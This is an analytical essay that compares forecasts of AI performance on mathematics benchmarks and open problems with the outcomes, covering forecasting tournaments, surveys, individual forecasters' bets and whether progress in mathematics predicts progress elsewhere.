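Steinhardt had based his MATH forecast partly on a list of specific improvements developers might make, such as larger models and better use of written reasoning. He had expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He also forgot that larger models usually train on more data. The exercise suggests that forecasts improve when people ask where the next gains will come from, but it covers only two questions.

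The rules also affected the 2023 result. The 69.6% came from Lightman and colleagues, whose system took the most common of many answers. Their 78.2%, which used a trained grader, didn't count because the grader had learned from data that the rules excluded. A few weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but the rules barred calculators. A forecast of 80% was therefore about 10 points too high, but would have been within 5 points if either of the higher scores had counted.

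### What superforecasters and experts expected of the olympiad

The largest miss on mathematics in a formal forecasting contest was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

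| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each group was about equally surprised by the MMLU and MATH results. Superforecasters gave the MMLU result a slightly lower probability than the MATH result, and experts gave it a slightly higher one. Only the olympiad result stands out. An olympiad gold depends on written proofs, and in 2022 nobody had a good series of past proof scores to extrapolate from.

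Some of the superforecasters' pessimism about MATH came from out-of-date information. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt says this was because they missed Minerva, which came out at about the time they submitted their forecasts. They later raised their forecasts but still gave the eventual result less than half the probability that the experts did.

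Both groups expected much more progress on green technology than occurred, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, so the superforecasters' poor forecasts on AI didn't reflect a general lack of skill.

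Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Minerva and GPT-4 came out within two years of that analysis.

### Why the 40% forecast for FrontierMath was right

The most accurate forecast of a mathematics score came from a survey of predictions for 2025 run by AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI. Most of its 421 respondents were early in AI-related careers and expected very capable AI soon. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

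The table shows this survey and the 2021 contest on the log-odds scale. The last column divides the actual rise by the expected one, so 1.0 is a perfect forecast and 2.0 means scores rose twice as much as forecasters expected. For FrontierMath and the programming test SWE-Bench Verified, the starting point is the score OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
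|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 43.9% | 57.1% | about 68% | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

The worst and best forecasts in the table are both for mathematics. The individual answers in the 2025 survey show no clear pattern either. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of the ranges contained it, compared with 70.0% for Cybench and 87.0% for SWE-Bench Verified. The lowest figure, 57.7%, was for the revenue of AI companies.

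Luck contributed a lot to the median forecast's accuracy, because two errors offset each other. According to Epoch AI's review of the survey, forecasts made before the o3 announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Respondents who started from o3's score were also using OpenAI's figure of about 24%, but Epoch AI measured the result they were forecasting, and its best measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

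Faulty questions also held the score down. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review had expected the score to clearly pass 50% in 2025, and thought that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. He blamed his mistake on trusting the benchmark's difficulty tiers too much and overreacting to o3. Epoch AI's audit five months later suggests that without the faulty questions, the score of 40.7% could have been between 61% and 71%, so his forecast may have been close to the models' actual ability.

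The same errors probably made it almost impossible for one forecasting question to resolve "yes". Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved "no". One reason people gave for expecting a lower score was an error rate of "probably 10%". A third of the problems were unsolvable, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored 67%.

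### Todd's forecast for 2026

In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and estimated that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

The best score in mid-2025 was 19%. On the log-odds scale, Todd expected a rise of 0.70, and the apparent rise, to 94%, was 4.20, six times as much. But he forecast scores on the first version of the test, and the 94% comes from the corrected version. Multiplying the 94% by the share of problems that were sound in the first version makes it comparable with his forecast.

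| Assumed share of sound problems | 94% on the first version | Rise from 19% | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 94% | 4.20 | 6.0 |
| 67% | 63% | 1.97 | 2.8 |
| 57% | 54% | 1.59 | 2.3 |

Correcting for the faulty questions therefore removes more than half of the error, but the forecast was still much too low. Even before Epoch AI had corrected anything, models had passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early, scoring 40.7% on the first version of the test at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's higher token limit may account for some of that.

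Todd's programming forecast was less accurate at that point. He had forecast that at the end of 2026 models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, but they scored 53% by the end of 2025. That is 1.3 above his forecast on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.4 above for FrontierMath.

Most of his other forecasts were closer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. Todd predicted that models would reach six hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and he appears to be on track. Most of the panel had expected three hours, which models reached in April. He may even have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue.

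Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale. Measured in log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is almost as big as one from 10% to 20% (0.81), and much bigger than one from 10% to 12% (0.20). By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

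### New methods and long horizons

Forecasts over shorter periods have not always been more accurate. The 2022 forecast for MATH covered only ten months and was far off, while the 2025 forecast for FrontierMath covered a year and was accurate. In the first case, the forecasters had seen results only from models that did badly without the new method used in Minerva, which combined extra mathematical training with written reasoning. By early 2025, o1 and o3 had already shown what reinforcement learning on checkable answers could do, and most of that year's gains came from developers doing more of it.

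Forecasters in 2021 also had fewer past scores to work from. They had little more than the results in the original MATH paper, in which models of very different sizes all scored between about 3% and 7%, and a line through those points is almost flat. By 2025, scores on many benchmarks had already climbed from the bottom of the curve to the top, so survey respondents could use them as a guide.

Some people who had a trend to extend didn't use it. Tamay Besiroglu, later of Epoch AI, and Matthew Barnett once offered a bet at even odds that AI would be slow to reach several milestones by 2026, including a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator. On the page for Manifold's prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them explains that they hadn't realised they should expect to lose if past trends continued.

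Forecasting by extending trends has a good record in general. In the 2022 tournament, the average individual forecaster did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about rare events or quantities that move slowly, but it would have forecast MATH scores very badly.

Forecasts about unsolved problems have been much worse than forecasts about benchmark scores. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard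 problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and having new ideas.

That expectation was understandable, because models had trained on known answers, and few people avoided the mistake. Even after the Navier-Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the prize problems would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

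People were also overconfident about AI in general. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers a set of questions about AI and had them answer each with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he points out that the ranges for a question about programming contests were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

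### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, attaches numbers to his views on AI, which makes them unusually easy to check. In March 2025 he and Besiroglu, who by then was betting on fast progress, agreed on a wager. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, AI could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, adds that the AI would have to work without detailed guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which implies that he thought Besiroglu had at most a 25% chance of winning.

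In July 2025, after the olympiad golds, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not on the horizon. Willison (2025) quotes his reasoning that an olympiad contestant has about an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. The obstacles Litt listed, including long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards, also keep AI from doing many other jobs.

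He developed this view in an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026. He saw nothing special about mathematics, because models were good at some parts of it and bad at others, as in every other field. He thought they were held back because they couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. He wouldn't be surprised if they did good mathematical research once they could do software projects of that length.

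Litt also argued that mathematics benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. A person solving a hard problem often has to realize that some intermediate result must exist and then prove it. A model that has learned the whole literature already knows the result, so it can solve the problem with much less reasoning. Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, offered some support from FrontierMath, whose problems are rated for the background knowledge, amount of working and creativity they need. Google's Gemini did worse on problems that needed more background or more working, but its results did not correlate with the creativity ratings.

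On this basis, Litt still thought 25% was about right for the bet, or perhaps a little low. He expected AI to solve none of the remaining prize problems by itself within ten years, and he put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis in that time at 15%.

| Litt's forecast, January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 25% for *Annals*-level papers by AI by 2030 | He expected to lose by February 2026 and conceded in August |
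| No prize problem solved by AI alone within ten years | OpenAI's model solved Navier-Stokes in September 2026 |
| 15% for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026 |

He conceded the bet before its terms were strictly met. No AI-written paper had appeared in the *Annals*, but OpenAI had just released solutions to ten long-standing problems, and he thought such a paper would follow very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that he had always known models had far more knowledge than any person, but had thought the abilities they lacked would be hard for them to gain. Some were much easier to gain than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because models could compensate with what they already did extremely well.

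Litt's description of the models was therefore more accurate than his forecast. He had said that they knew a great deal but used a narrow range of methods, and in August he still thought their best work covered only a "small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He hadn't expected such narrow ability to be enough for an *Annals* paper, because he had imagined that an AI able to write one could write any of them.

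His claim that mathematics isn't special has held up less well. If it were right, models should have begun completing months-long software tasks at about the time they began solving famous open problems. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that models could do with 80% reliability would take a person about three hours. A month later OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and within eight months the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, had been settled too. This comparison is rough because software tasks are easier to order by length than theorems are, but the difference is large.

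### Does progress in mathematics lead to progress elsewhere?

If mathematics were an early sign of general progress, other fields should have sped up after it. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) has the most useful evidence, because it made forecasts for five kinds of task in January 2026 and scored them in August. For each kind, it gave AI an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

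| Kind of task | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous, but done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure: not done |
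| Making videos | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a short film of festival quality: not done |
| Organising events | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

Progress was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and event planning. Overall, models were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than the author had expected. The author warns that the tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which favours AI.

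The result of the forecast about a paper for a top journal is ambiguous. By August, AI agents had produced more than a dozen computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for open questions. But several mathematically minded readers doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves, and no program can check the clarity of an explanation the way Lean checks a proof.

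The Riemann proof sharpened the disagreement over what AI's mathematical ability predicts about its other abilities. According to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI describes a less alarming possibility, that the ability doesn't reach far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

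Both views predict fast progress in work that a computer can check, and the forecasting record supports that. In 2025, scores on Cybench and OSWorld, whose tasks a program can mark, both rose by about 2.1 on the log-odds scale and beat the forecasts. It is less clear that mathematics improved first. FrontierMath scores rose by 3.5 that year if measured from the 2% that models scored before o3, but by only 0.8 if measured from o3's 24%. The gains came close enough together that mathematics looks more like one of several fields improving at once than an early sign of progress in the others.

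The disagreement is about how much valuable work can be put in a form that can be checked. Litt wrote in September 2026 that models arguably still do worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results, none of which has an automatic test. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he nevertheless advises mathematicians against rebuilding their profession around those skills, because he expects models to improve faster than universities can adapt.
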